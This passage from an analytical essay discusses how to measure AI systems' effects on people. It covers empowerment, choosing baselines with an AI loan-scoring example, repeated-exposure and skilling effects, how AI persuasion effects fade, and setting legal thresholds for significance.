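It may be more useful to measure how an AI system affects people's options. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* calculates a human's empowerment given how a robot behaves, so a researcher could compare two versions of the robot. If a person can leave a building by four exits and the robot blocks two of them, the person's empowerment at that point falls from 2 bits to 1. The drop is measured against a baseline, as an impact should be, but the measure still treats every exit as equally valuable, even if only one is safe in a fire.

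### Choosing a baseline

The choice of baseline depends on the purpose of the measurement, so no formula can determine it. If an applicant was refused a loan because of an AI score, that remains true even if a scorecard would have led to the same refusal. For her complaint, the sensible comparison is with the decision the officer would have made without the score, or with the decision the law required.

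A bank deciding whether the AI system is worth its price should compare it with the scorecard. The same comparison seems fair for a claim that the system deserves legal status because of its impact. If 98% of the bank's decisions would be the same with the scorecard instead, most of the 14% is not a reason to treat this particular system as special.

The baseline can be uncertain even when its purpose is clear. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that AI persuasion might leave citizens better informed, depending on what it replaces. Much political advocacy is selective or misleading, so even an inaccurate chatbot could inform people better than some campaigns do, though it would be worse than a conversation with a well-informed neighbour.

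### Delayed and diffuse effects

A system's influence can change as people get used to it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, distinguish four effects that a short trial could confuse. To apply their distinctions to the loan example, suppose that after a year the bank finds these approval rates:

- 62% among officers who have never seen the AI score;
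- 54% among officers who see it for the first time;
- 50% among officers who have used it all year;
- 58% among officers who used it all year and have just lost access to it.

| Effect | Comparison | Change in approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use with no use | −8 points |
| Habituation | A year's use with first use | −4 points |
| Global | A year's use with no use | −12 points |
| Skilling | Loss of access after a year with no use | −4 points |

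A one-day trial would detect only the immediate effect. Under the skilling effect, the score still influences officers after the bank removes it, perhaps because they have learned from it or lost confidence in their own judgement. Officers who had stopped using the score would then be a different baseline from officers who had never used it.

Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with repeated exposure. The Dane County trial randomised individual cases, so the judge could have learned from the assessments in some cases and applied the lesson in cases without them, which would make the two groups look more alike than they should. Imai and colleagues later tested for such spillovers and found none, but acknowledged that the test might have been too weak to detect them. Wang and Baiocchi recommend introducing and withdrawing the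 tool at different times for different people, with some always having it and others never having it.

Other effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. These figures are for a single conversation, and someone who talks to a chatbot every day might be influenced for longer.

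Small effects spread across many people are difficult to detect. If an AI score reduced the loan approval rate by 0.1 percentage points, a trial would need about 3.7 million applications in each group to detect the change reliably. Across 10 million applications a year, 10,000 fewer people would get a loan. If every lender used the same score, researchers would have no unaffected lender for comparison, and refused applicants could not turn to a lender that didn't use it.

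### Weighing effects and deciding what is significant

The loan figures count every changed decision equally, but a wrongful refusal may leave a family without a home, while a wrongful approval costs the bank a few hundred euros. Combining different kinds of impact is even harder. Suppose one AI system changes 140 loan decisions and another injures two people. If a legislature counts an injury as 50 changed decisions, the loan system has the larger impact, by 140 to 100. If it counts an injury as 100, the other system does, by 200 to 140. As with the banking score, choosing the weights requires judgement.

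Statistical significance means that a result would be unlikely if there were no real effect, and even a tiny effect can be significant in a large enough study. The 1.9-point change that remained after several months was statistically significant, but that does not show whether it was large enough to justify any legal consequence.

Legislators and regulators chose the numerical thresholds in existing laws, and they would have to choose one for AI influence too. If the law applied to systems that changed more than 5% of decisions, it would cover the loan system at 14% but not at 2%. A percentage also doesn't show how many people are affected. If a small lender had ten applications, a system that changed 14% of the decisions would affect one or two people, while the 0.1-point reduction would leave 10,000 people without a loan and still be far below the threshold.
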